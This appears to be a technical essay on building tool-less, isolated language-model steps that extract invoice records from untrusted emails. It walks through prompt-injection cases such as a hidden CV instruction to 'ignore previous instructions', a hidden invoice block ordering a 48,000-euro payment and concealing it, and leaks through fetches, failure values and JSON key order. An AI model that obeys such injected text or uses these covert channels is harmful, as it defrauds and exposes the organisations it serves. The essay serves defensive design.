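# Designing a sandboxed language model step that reads untrusted content and changes nothing except its structured output

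## What an ingestion model does and why it is isolated

An ingestion model is a call to a language model that reads text from an outside source and returns a structured record of it. Companies use such calls to turn emails, web pages, contracts and CVs into rows that ordinary software can store, sort and act on. The record follows an output schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it must have and the values each field may take, such as a date, an amount or one of four currency codes. Hand-written parsers can do the same job for layouts a programmer has seen before. The main reason to use a language model is that it also handles most layouts nobody anticipated.

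Much of the text an ingestion model reads is untrusted content, meaning input that someone other than the system's owner or user could have written. Some of those writers want the system to do something for them, so the design isolates the step that reads their text. The model can change only the value it returns, called the step's declared output. This is either a record that matches the schema or a fixed value that signals failure. Any other change outside the step, such as a network request, a file write or a change in stored memory, is a side effect, and an isolated design permits none.

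Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day from its suppliers, and an ingestion model turns each one into an invoice record. A first draft of the record format might include the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the due date and a bank account. A payment system then uses the records to make payments. It is the acting system in this example, meaning the software (in other designs, a second model) that receives the declared output and can move money or change data.

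### How text turns into effects

A language model only produces text. To let it search a mailbox or send a message, developers describe a set of tools in the prompt and write code that scans the output for requests to use them. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) describes a minimal version in which the developer tells the model to write a line such as `action:search_email(search terms go here)` to request a search. Ordinary code detects that pattern, runs the search, and puts the results into the next prompt.

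Commercial interfaces work the same way with more structure. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a block with a tool's name and arguments, the developer's code runs the operation, and the result goes back to the model in a new request. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes an equivalent five-step flow, in which the application executes code in the third step. One of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders.

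When a model writes "pay 48,000 euros to this account", money moves only if the surrounding program has a handler for that text and the text is in the right format. Without payment code, the output is just a string. A designer can therefore prevent the payment by removing the handler, without having to make the model refuse anything.

Some tools, however, run on the provider's servers. Anthropic runs web search, web fetch and code execution this way, and usually finishes the work before the response reaches the customer. A developer who enables web fetch can't prevent a fetch by refusing to execute requests in the output, because the fetch has usually already happened. "The application decides" therefore has to cover the settings the application uses to call the model, as well as what it does with the reply.

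### Prompt injection and the worst-case assumption

Prompt injection is text in the content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model approves it, the candidate has steered a system they never had access to.

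The attack works because the application joins its own instructions and the CV into a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. In SQL injection, which looks similar, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which put the supplied value in a slot that the database engine never interprets as a command. David C argues that language models have no such slot and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which discusses the company's browser agent, says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

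Success rates for indirect prompt injection have been falling. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models with tools. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to provoke, so the organisers present the rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

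Later models appear to do even better. In posts from the summer of 2026, Willison described a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its newer models running in its coding tool with automatic screening of actions. He also described a public challenge in which people sent an assistant 6,000 emails and nobody extracted its secret.

Willison accepts that the labs' training seems to be working but still advises against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution makes sense because zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 1 in 2,000. An attacker can send 2,000 emails to an accounts department for almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble those in the test, so it doesn't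 cover someone who adapts an attack to a particular defence.

Designers of isolated steps therefore assume that the model may obey the attacker completely. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on a paper of the same name, writes that an attacker who can get tokens into the prompt controls everything that happens next, including any tool calls. David C describes the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. He also cites a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. By this rule, a model that reads a supplier's email should not have a login to the company's payment system, because no company would give the supplier one.

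The assumption is pessimistic, since the model will read nearly all of the 10,000 emails correctly and ignore many of the attacks. But it removes the need to estimate how often injection works. The designer can instead work out what the worst possible output would do, and the answer does not change with the next model release.

### Willison's two models

Willison published his design in April 2023, using the example of an assistant that reads a user's email and also acts on it. He described the danger as a confused deputy, the standard security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. His design splits the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and has the tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted content and has none. The designer expects that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment".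 The Controller, which is ordinary software, calls both models and passes values between them.

Willison works through a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The Controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email and names a variable, `$VAR1`, to hold it.
2. The Controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a quarantined call with the prompt "Summarize this: `$VAR1`". The Controller swaps in the real text, runs the quarantined model, and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
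4. The privileged model asks the Controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model receives two names and no content. Each name is an opaque reference to a stored value, which the model can pass on without reading. A hidden instruction in the email can ruin the summary, but it never enters the prompt of the privileged model, which can call tools.

An ingestion model is a quarantined model in this sense, though it usually relies on an exception Willison made to his own rule. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, ordinary code can check that the output is one of them and then pass it on directly instead of through a variable. An invoice record stretches that exception from one category to several fields. Some fields, such as a currency code, fit the exception well, but others, such as a supplier's name or a line of description, can hold text that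 another model might follow as instructions.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than a single assistant and less pleasant to use, and one careless feature that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats its purpose. It also doesn't stop displayed text from persuading a user to paste private data into a hostile website. In April 2025 he added a note that researchers at Google DeepMind had pointed out a potential flaw in the pattern and published a more developed system.

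*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), the paper Willison was commenting on, gives an example that shows a weakness. A quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the Controller stores it in a variable. The privileged model then calls the email tool with that variable as the recipient. If hidden text made the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, the message goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model was not injected.

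### The guiding principle

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including Willison's, derived from a common principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the design must make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions with negative side effects on the system or its environment. At a minimum, the agent must lose access to tools that could break the system's integrity or confidentiality. Its output also should not leak data, for instance through an embedded link, or manipulate what an agent does later.

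Filters that look for injected instructions cannot meet the principle's standard of "impossible" on their own. They make attacks harder, but they rely on heuristics and guarantee nothing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and their patterns work by giving up the ability to carry out arbitrary tasks.

One of their examples is similar to the invoice company. An agent has to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. In the naive version, a single file can contain instructions to read other files and send them to an attacker. In the safer version, a separate model call reads each file and returns only a Boolean value indicating whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same with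 a real invoice. A good standard for any ingestion step seems to be that injection should gain the attacker as little as possible beyond what an ordinary false document would.

Taken literally, the principle would forbid the invoice company's whole pipeline, because a supplier's email is supposed to lead to a payment, which is a consequential action. A workable reading is that the email may supply values, while trusted code written beforehand determines which actions exist and when they run. A record that matches the schema can still contain false values, and the acting system must handle that problem.

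### One hostile email in two designs

Suppose an attacker posing as a known supplier sends an invoice for 4,200 euros that contains a block of text hidden from human readers. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the hiding methods that the security firm Barracuda finds most often: HTML comments, text made invisible by the page styling, Base64 encoding and zero-width characters. In the hidden text, the attacker claims that the finance department has approved an urgent payment of 48,000 euros to a certain account, and tells the model to make the payment and file the invoice as normal.

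In the first design, one agent reads the mail and has tools to make payments, search the mailbox and send messages. If the model follows the instructions in the hidden block, it emits a well-formed payment request, which the application executes because the agent has permission to make payments. The agent then files an ordinary record for 4,200 euros, so the invoice log looks normal. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it was concealed in this way. OpenAI demonstrated a comparable failure in its own browser agent. Its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO.

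In the second design an ingestion model reads the same email with no tools at all.

| What the hidden text asks for | One agent with payment and mail tools | Ingestion model without tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay 48,000 euros to the attacker | The application makes the payment | No code exists to execute the request |
| Forward other suppliers' invoices | The agent finds them and sends them | The model has one email and cannot send anything |
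| Put a different bank account in this record | Possible | Possible |
| Make this invoice fail or disappear | Possible | Possible |

The third row is the main concern because injection can make the record differ from what the email shows. A clerk who opens the email to check it sees the supplier's familiar account number, while the record holds another. Ordinary invoice fraud, which prints the false account number in plain sight, doesn't create this mismatch.

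Free text in the output gives the attacker more options. Mascellino describes a real-world case from Barracuda in which a hidden block in an invoice email told the summarising assistant to add a fake priority action. The action, a change to the vendor's payment details, was meant to get an employee to wire money to the attacker. The assistant does not need a payment tool for this attack to work, because the employee makes the payment.

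The second column of results also depends on giving the model one email at a time. If an engineer put fifty emails into each call to save money, one hostile email could alter the other forty-nine records or copy their contents into its own record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a quarantined model keeps access to any sensitive data in its prompt and can still produce output the attacker chooses. The invoice company should therefore process its 10,000 daily emails in 10,000 separate calls.

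## Defining which effects are allowed and what counts as a violation

A reviewer can check an ingestion step only against a written rule for what it may change. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, supply a useful notation. They model a tool as a function that takes a datastore and some arguments and returns an updated datastore and a result, so side effects show up in the return value next to the answer. The ingestion step has the same shape:

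step(d, x) = (d', y)

Here d is the state of the world before the call, d' is the state afterwards, x is the untrusted content, such as one supplier's email, and y is the value the step returns. The step conforms to its contract if d' = d and y is either a record that matches the schema or the fixed failure value.

In Costa and colleagues' model, only tool calls can change the datastore, so by definition a query to the language model never does. The designer of a real system has to enforce this.

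Whether an effect counts as a violation also depends on where the step starts and stops. At the invoice company, ordinary code fetches each email before the step starts and passes its text in as x. If the step opened the mailbox itself, the mail server might mark the message as read, and d' would no longer equal d. The step includes the validator, the ordinary code that checks the output, so the step returns the failure value if the model's reply doesn't match the schema. The caller saves the record to the invoice table after the step returns.

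A programming language can enforce part of this. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a framework in Scala 3 whose types record which capabilities, such as file or network access, a function can use. Its wrapper for sensitive data accepts only functions that hold no capabilities and so can't write a file or send a request. The whole ingestion step can't pass this test because calling a hosted model requires a network request, but the parsing and validation code around the call can.

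### Declared exceptions

Every real call has side effects. Each of the company's 10,000 daily calls adds a log line, raises the bill, takes time, and may leave a cache entry, so every call violates the contract if it is read literally. If reviewers instead agree informally to ignore "the usual overhead", nobody knows what that phrase covers.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty for a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Total isolation, under which the program calls no other program, would be enough, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry a signal. The customer's bill can also leak data, since the program's owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format could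 cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. For channels that are too difficult to close, he suggested limiting the number of bits they can carry.

The practical version of this is a list of declared exceptions. Each entry names a change, puts a bound on how much the content can influence it, and names the people who can observe it. The invoice company's list might look like this:

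| Change | Bound on the content's influence | Who can observe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log line | A message number, a start time and one of four status codes, so 2 bits | Operations team |
| Bill | Output capped at 400 tokens, so 401 possible counts, or under 9 bits | Finance team, model provider |
| Elapsed time | Every result released 30 seconds after the start, so 0 bits after release | Model provider sees the true time |
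| Cache entry | Only the fixed instructions cached, never the email | Model provider |

For the last column, Costa and colleagues label each piece of data with the set of people allowed to read it, and anything computed from two pieces gets the intersection of their sets. Data may enter a channel only if everyone who reads the channel is in the data's set. If only the accounts department may read supplier emails and the operations team reads the log, no text from an email may appear in the log. Error messages can easily break this rule. A validator that logs "invalid currency" followed by the rejected value copies a string chosen by the attacker into a file that other people, and perhaps other models, will read.

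*AgentSecBench* (2026) also allows exceptions in its security standard, "intent-to-execution noninterference with permitted leakage". It distinguishes prompt instructions from boundaries that software enforces. By that distinction, a prompt telling the model to return only the record can't enforce any part of the contract.

The list will probably never be complete. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and a modern ingestion step, with a hosted model and several libraries, is much more complex than that.

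### Four kinds of deviation

Malformed output is the mildest deviation. For example, the model writes "euros" where the schema allows only four currency codes, or it adds a sentence after the record. Many cases don't involve an attack, such as when a long invoice hits the 400-token cap and the record is cut off. The validator returns the failure value and nothing else changes.

In a blocked attempt, something inside the step requests an effect and a control refuses it. For example, the process tries to open a connection to an outside address, and the firewall drops it. An attempt belongs to this class only if some component received the request. If the model writes text that looks like a tool call, but no code looks for tool calls, it has produced malformed output.

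A completed effect breaks the contract. If an engineer has left the provider's web fetch switched on, hidden text can make the model fetch an address that contains the invoice details, which sends them to the attacker's server. This breaks the contract even if the output record is valid, because d' differs from d.

The last class consists of effects that nobody was recording. For example, a library converts an HTML email to plain text before the model sees it, and loads a remote image in the process. The sender learns that the company has processed the email, and when. If nobody logs the library's traffic, the company's records contain no trace of this. The company usually has to find such effects from outside, for example by capturing all network traffic during a test, and then either fix them or add them to the list of exceptions. Lampson noted in 1973 that a program that leaks generally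 leaves no sign of it, unlike one that does its job badly, which produces wrong answers that people can notice.

A well-formed record with the wrong bank account conforms to the contract, so it falls into none of the four classes. The contract leaves the record's accuracy to later checks.

### Whether a blocked attempt is a violation

The equation doesn't settle this, because it compares the world before and after the call, and a blocked attempt leaves both the same.

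There is a reasonable case for not counting a refused connection as a violation. The design assumes that the model may obey the attacker completely, so a refused connection is expected and shows that the firewall works. Attackers can also inflate the company's count, since every hostile email may add a violation. Counts aren't comparable between designs either, because an agent with a monitored fetch tool logs every refused fetch, while a step without tools may log nothing even if the two models behave identically. Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that obeying an injected instruction is a poor test of insecurity, because the attacker may gain nothing they couldn't have gotten with an honest request.

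The main reason to count a blocked attempt as a violation is that the output record may also be compromised. If hidden text persuaded the model to request a connection, the same text may have changed the bank account in the output. Ignoring the attempt would then mean paying from a record that a compromised call produced. A blocked attempt also means that only one control prevented the effect, and someone may later misconfigure that control. Lampson's work on confinement took a similar view, since he expected that a misbehaving program might be trapped as a result of trying to escape. Finally, if the sender receives an error message that depends on what the monitor refused, the attempt has had an effect despite being blocked.

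Counting attempted effects as violations seems right, mainly because an attempt makes the record suspect. The company should keep separate totals for attempted and completed effects, since a single completed effect means that the isolation failed, while a rise in attempts may only mean that more people are attacking. Libraries that check for updates or send usage statistics will probably cause some false alarms.

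### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

Security researchers have stricter definitions of "no effect", and comparing them with the contract shows what it leaves out.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference. It treats a system as a machine that users operate with commands. A group of users G does not interfere with another user if, for every possible history of commands, removing G's commands and replaying the rest leaves that user's output unchanged. In one example, the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with a user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will always tell that user that it doesn't exist. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer both worked, reports that the theory has been quite successful as a formal basis for military multilevel security policies.

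For the ingestion step, G is the step and the user is anyone other than the caller that receives the record. Until the payment system uses a record, deleting the day's 10,000 calls should change nothing that anyone else sees. This is close to d' = d, and each declared exception specifies a person for whom the equality fails by a bounded amount.

The whole pipeline can't meet this standard, because a useful payment system sends confirmations and queries that depend on the company's private data. Costa and colleagues find noninterference too restrictive for agents for the same reason. In their setting, it would in effect forbid any tool call that may write somewhere public after a call that may have read something secret.

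They settle for explicit secrecy, which Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed in *Explicit Secrecy* to describe what taint tracking guarantees. Taint tracking attaches a label to data and copies it to whatever a program computes from that data. The test for explicit secrecy treats the sequence of operations from one run as a fixed function and applies it to two datastores that differ only in their secrets. The public parts of the two datastores must match afterwards.

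Because the test fixes the sequence in advance, it ignores what an observer could learn from the choice of sequence. Suppose the payment system replies "Invoice received" if the supplier named in the record has an open order, and "Please contact us" if not. Explicit secrecy accepts this design because both replies are constants that contain no secret, but the sender still learns whether the supplier has an open order. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, and also leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model. They defend the weaker standard as practical and note that web browsers and the Android tracker TaintDroid have adopted it.

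### Relative security and the reference agent

Dongol instead asks what an injection adds to the leaks the system would have anyway. He considers agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. Ordinary code runs the plan, a language model does steps such as summarising, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call and every untrusted read. He compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content.

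He defines a leak as a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart, because two runs with the same attacker input but different secrets let the attacker observe different things. The deployed agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair the deployed agent leaks, even if it does so in response to a different input.

Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" instead, and the model obeys. The attacker could have learned the same thing with a genuine meeting request, so relative security accepts this. If the injection also extracts a password reset code, relative security rejects the agent, because no email makes the reference reveal the code. Dongol compares the definitions on these two agents and a third, which sends the attacker one of two public constants:

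| What the agent sends the attacker | Noninterference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The calendar, as the plan intends | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| A reset code, which the plan never sends | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| A constant 1 or 0, chosen by an injected answer that depends on private notes | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Designers don't have to write a release policy for each task, because the honest agent's behaviour serves as the policy. Dongol also proves that limits on what the reference reveals apply to a relatively secure deployed agent. For example, if the reference reveals at most the calendar, so does the deployed agent.

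The definition covers which secrets an attacker can distinguish, but not how much the attacker learns at once. For example, a plan might accept one guess at a secret and reply only whether the guess was right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter uniform version that rejects this. An agent whose monitor denies everything passes trivially, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job. Removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure by taking away the reference's matching leak.

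For the invoice company, the framework's largest gap is that it covers only leaks. An injection that diverts 48,000 euros without revealing anything is what Dongol calls hijacking, which he leaves out of scope.

### The three axes of the threat model

Each of Dongol's verdicts holds for a stated attacker, which he describes along three axes.

What the attacker can observe can change whether the same behavior counts as a violation. An event-level attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach them. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. An attacker with views can also see refusals, or which pages the agent reads from the attacker's own server. Suppose the user approves the exact text of each reply, and an injection tries to send private data instead. The monitor allows the injected message only if it equals the approved reply, so an event-level attacker learns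 nothing. But if the two are equal, the reply goes out one step early, and a step-level attacker can tell. The event-level definition also misses what a real recipient could learn by counting messages, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages arrive between reads.

Dongol lets the attacker control the model by choosing which texts it treats as instructions and when it obeys them. This defeats spotlighting, which marks untrusted content and asks the model not to obey it, because the attacker can choose a model that treats marked text as instructions anyway. A trusted filter that removes everything the model would treat as an instruction does give relative security, for every plan and monitor. Dongol suggests that an interface that passes on only values of a fixed schema could serve as such a filter. An ingestion model might therefore protect a second model further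 along, provided that no value the schema allows can work as an instruction. It would be hard to show this for a schema with a free-text field.

An injected instruction that the model obeys may make a single tool call, run a small program, or, where the model has no tools, corrupt the answer. If the ingestion model is properly isolated, an attacker can only corrupt its answer.

### The fence theorem and its assumptions

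A fence is a monitor rule that revokes tools when the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that, for every plan, the agent is relatively secure at the event level if the monitor permanently revokes, at the first untrusted read, every tool an injection could call. Such a monitor silently refuses every injected call, so the attacker sees what the reference agent would have shown them.

The fence has to be up before the agent reads the email. If it goes up after the agent has read both the email and a secret, the model can send the secret before the fence is in place. Raising it after the email but before the secret still leaves anything in memory from earlier sessions exposed.

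The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model's schedule for obeying doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies. It leaves out tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. Runs that may never end need the further condition that the model can't go on obeying forever. Dongol also lists seven assumptions about the deployment:

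- Trusted code runs the plan, and the model can't skip or alter its steps.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor, which rules on requests one by one.
- Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user a reply must not load an outside image, for instance.
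- A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content, including long-term memory.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders fails this.

His smaller cases show what happens when a condition fails. If a loop grants the tools again while an old email is still in the context, instructions in that email can trigger them. If an injected program can overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, the plan's own message leaks the secret, and there is no injected call for the fence to block. A limit of one outgoing message doesn't help if the injected message goes out first. Reading can also leak a secret, because an injected program can load one of two pages from the attacker's server depending on the secret, and the attacker can see which page was requested.

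If the ingestion step starts without tools, there are none to revoke. Running each email in its own call gives it a fresh session, as long as no memory carries over between calls. The assumption about invisible refusals still needs attention, as the next cases show.

Dongol checked the whole theory, including verdicts on 25 example agents, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The formalization is about 31,600 lines long, and he produced the proofs with help from Claude Code. Machine checking makes an error in the logic unlikely, but it doesn't help a deployment that breaks one of the seven assumptions.

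### What a model without tools can still leak

Three of the verdicts concern Willison's two-model design, in which the quarantined model only answers queries. In the simplest case, the plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. An injected model quotes the notes in its reply, whereas an honest model would use only the email. Dongol proves that this agent is not relatively secure, even though the quarantined model makes no tool calls.

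He then adds tags in the style of CaMeL, a system that labels values and checks the labels before each tool call. The notes are private, so any answer computed from them is private too, and the monitor blocks it. This agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the monitor also blocks the honest reply. The agent leaks again if the attacker can see the contents of blocked requests, for example in a public log, because a blocked message may quote the notes. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless here, but in another of Dongol's cases the name reveals information, because the secret is whether the user has granted permission for that tool.

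Tag checks don't catch every leak. In the third case (the last row of the table above), the plan sends a public 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both constants pass the tag check, so the attacker learns one fact about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this kind of leak, while Dongol leaves the problem to future work.

The invoice company could easily create the plainest case by accident. An engineer adds the list of suppliers and their bank accounts to the prompt so that the model can match misspelled names. The company also sends an automatic acknowledgement that quotes the invoice number. An attacker sends an email telling the model to put another supplier's account number in the invoice number field, and the acknowledgement delivers it to the attacker. If the field accepts a string of that length, the step still conformed to the contract as written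 above, because it changed nothing itself and its record matched the schema.

The contract therefore needs to limit what the step reads as well as what it changes. The output y may depend on the email and the fixed instructions, but not on anything else in d. If only the company's other data changes, the same email should still produce the same y, apart from the model's randomness. This is a small noninterference requirement, and the company can meet it by leaving the supplier list out of the prompt and matching names afterwards in ordinary code.

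If the list stays in, even the failure value can leak data. An attacker can send an email that instructs the model to return a broken record whenever a certain binary digit of another supplier's account number is 1. If the company automatically tells senders that it couldn't read their invoice, each email reveals one bit. A German IBAN contains 18 digits that identify the bank and the account, or about 60 bits, so about 60 emails would reveal them all. The company can prevent this leak by sending the same acknowledgement whether or not the step succeeded.

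## Choosing output fields that carry little an attacker can use

An attacker needs about 60 emails to steal an account number through the failure value because each email reveals a single bit. A full invoice record can reveal much more, and a record with a free-text field can reveal more still. The designer's choice of fields determines how much information each record can reveal and whether it can carry an instruction to a model that reads it later.

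### Counting the bits in an invoice record

A field's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it can take, so a Boolean carries one bit and a choice among k options carries log₂ k bits. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) applies the same formulas to web agents that leak private data through their requests. Whether an agent requests a page can reveal one bit, and which of k pages it requests can reveal log₂ k bits. The capacities of independent fields add up because their numbers of possible values multiply.

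A tighter version of the company's first draft drops the invoice number and the bank account, adds a Boolean for whether the email is an invoice at all, and keeps only the three currencies the company really pays in:

| Field | Allowed values | Number of values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is_invoice | True or false | 2 | 1.0 |
| supplier | A known supplier | 200 | 7.6 |
| currency | A code from a fixed list | 3 | 1.6 |
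| amount | Whole cents from 0 to 5,000,000 | 5,000,001 | 22.3 |
| due_date | A day in the coming year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Whole record | | About 2.19 trillion | 41.0 |

Now suppose an engineer adds a 200-character note for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. Printable ASCII has 95 characters, so each position can carry 6.57 bits and the whole note about 1,314 bits, which is 32 times as much as the other five fields together. If the field accepts any Unicode character, the note can carry about 4,000 bits.

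The prompt does not include the supplier list, so the model returns the supplier's name as text. Ordinary code must replace that name with a supplier number before anything else reads the record. The 7.6-bit figure applies only after this replacement.

Capacity doesn't measure how much money is at stake. The amount field takes up more than half of the 41 bits, and the attacker's 48,000 euros is under its limit of 50,000. Lowering the limit to 5,000 euros would reduce the capacity by only 3.3 bits, but it would cut the largest possible loss from one false record by 90%. Removing the bank account field probably does more good than counting bits or lowering limits. The payment system now pays into the account it has on file for the supplier, and the output has no field where hidden text could put a different one. But the company then needs a separate process for new suppliers and changed accounts.

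The count also assumes that each record can be written in only one way, but JSON, the usual format for such records, allows the five fields in any order. The 120 possible orders add another 6.9 bits. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, lists key order among the places where a compromised agent can hide data, along with invisible characters and runs of spaces. Ordinary code can close these channels by reading the values from the model's reply and writing a new record in a fixed order.

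### Why a fixed list can't carry an instruction

When two programs on an ordinary operating system exchange typed messages, the system can check each field deterministically against a fixed policy. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) contrasts this with apps on a language model platform, where data passes between contexts as natural language. It cites experiments in which no known defence reliably kept a model from outputting the word "purple". Ordinary code could delete that word afterwards, but an instruction can be phrased in too many ways for a list of forbidden strings to cover.

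When an output field accepts only a Boolean or a value from a fixed list, the programmer writes every possible value in advance. An attacker who completely controls the ingestion model can choose between "EUR" and "USD", but can't write their own text for a later model to read, as they could in a free-text field.

Even a short text field can carry an instruction. If the company allowed invoice numbers of up to 20 capital letters, digits and hyphens, an attacker could submit PRE-APPROVED-PAY-NOW. The designer can't rule out that a given model would act on that. A field of exactly ten digits carries about 33 bits and can't contain words.

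Costa and colleagues build this idea into FIDES, their planner for agents. Besides a value's permitted readers, its label in FIDES records who may have influenced it and what type it has. The types follow an order based on how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

The symbol ⊑ means "carries no more than", and an enum is a choice from a fixed list. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean for a use where it would reject untrusted text. This is a form of endorsement, in which trusted code decides to treat a value derived from untrusted content as fit for a sensitive use. Costa and colleagues justify it by arguing that a Boolean gives the untrusted content at most one bit of influence.

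In one example, a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner needs only one bit to decide what to do next, so it sends the emails to an isolated model that must answer true or false, and reads the answer. If the answer is true, a second isolated call extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

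One weakness of the ordering is that it ranks types without adding up bits. When FIDES combines two labelled values, the result gets the higher of their types. A value computed from a hundred untrusted Booleans can therefore still be labelled Boolean, even though the attacker has had a hundred bits of influence. A planner that asks enough yes-or-no questions about an email could receive far more information from it than the label indicates.

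Fields that carry the same number of bits can also differ in what they let an attacker do. Costa and colleagues suggest that the isolated model could choose from a list of tasks such as schedule_meeting, out_of_office_reply and forward_email. A choice among these three carries 1.6 bits, the same as the invoice company's currency field, but an attacker who can select forward_email may get a confidential message forwarded. A fixed list stops attackers from inventing actions, but they can still choose any action the programmer put on it.

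Costa and colleagues left schema enforcement out of their benchmark runs because most of the tasks didn't need it, so those results don't show how well the type ordering works.

### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested designs of this kind in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They start from Willison's two models and let the quarantined model send values directly to the privileged one, provided that each value is an integer, a floating-point number, a Boolean or a choice from a fixed list. They argue that numbers and Booleans can't express a command because a command needs some free text. The designer vets every string in a fixed list beforehand. Any other text stays in an opaque variable, as in Willison's design.

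The quarantined model may return several values, including arrays, but the designer caps the length of arrays to prevent what Jacob and colleagues call decoding attacks, in which a model might decode a long list of numbers as character codes and recover a sentence. Every number seems to need a limited range for the same reason. An integer with no upper limit can encode text of any length, and about 400 digits are enough for the 200-character note. The shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built uses scores from 0 to 10.

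They built three agents, each in a conventional version and a protected one.

The shopping agent searches a simulated store for a product that matches the user's request. An attacker plants a fake safety alert in a product review, claiming that the item is a banned substance and ordering the agent to leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model gives each review two scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Together, the scores carry 6.9 bits. The privileged agent sees only the number of reviews and the median of each score, so a single hostile review usually has little effect.

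The calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email, and the attacker asks it for the user's private calendar entries. In the protected version, the quarantined model converts the email thread into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed weekly grid, each carrying about 6 bits. The meeting description goes into an opaque variable.

The third agent fixes bugs, and the attacker adds a request for an unrelated file to the bug report. The schema here is much richer. It has a list of about 50 bug categories, an estimate of the fix's size, and a set of suspicious code regions, each with a file number, a role and two line numbers. Ordinary code converts the file number back into a path using an index it built before the run. A planner then uses this information to write three possible fixes. A judge that has seen the original bug report returns only the number of the fix it chooses, so the bug report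 contributes just 1.6 bits at this step.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, conventional → protected | Attack success, conventional → protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

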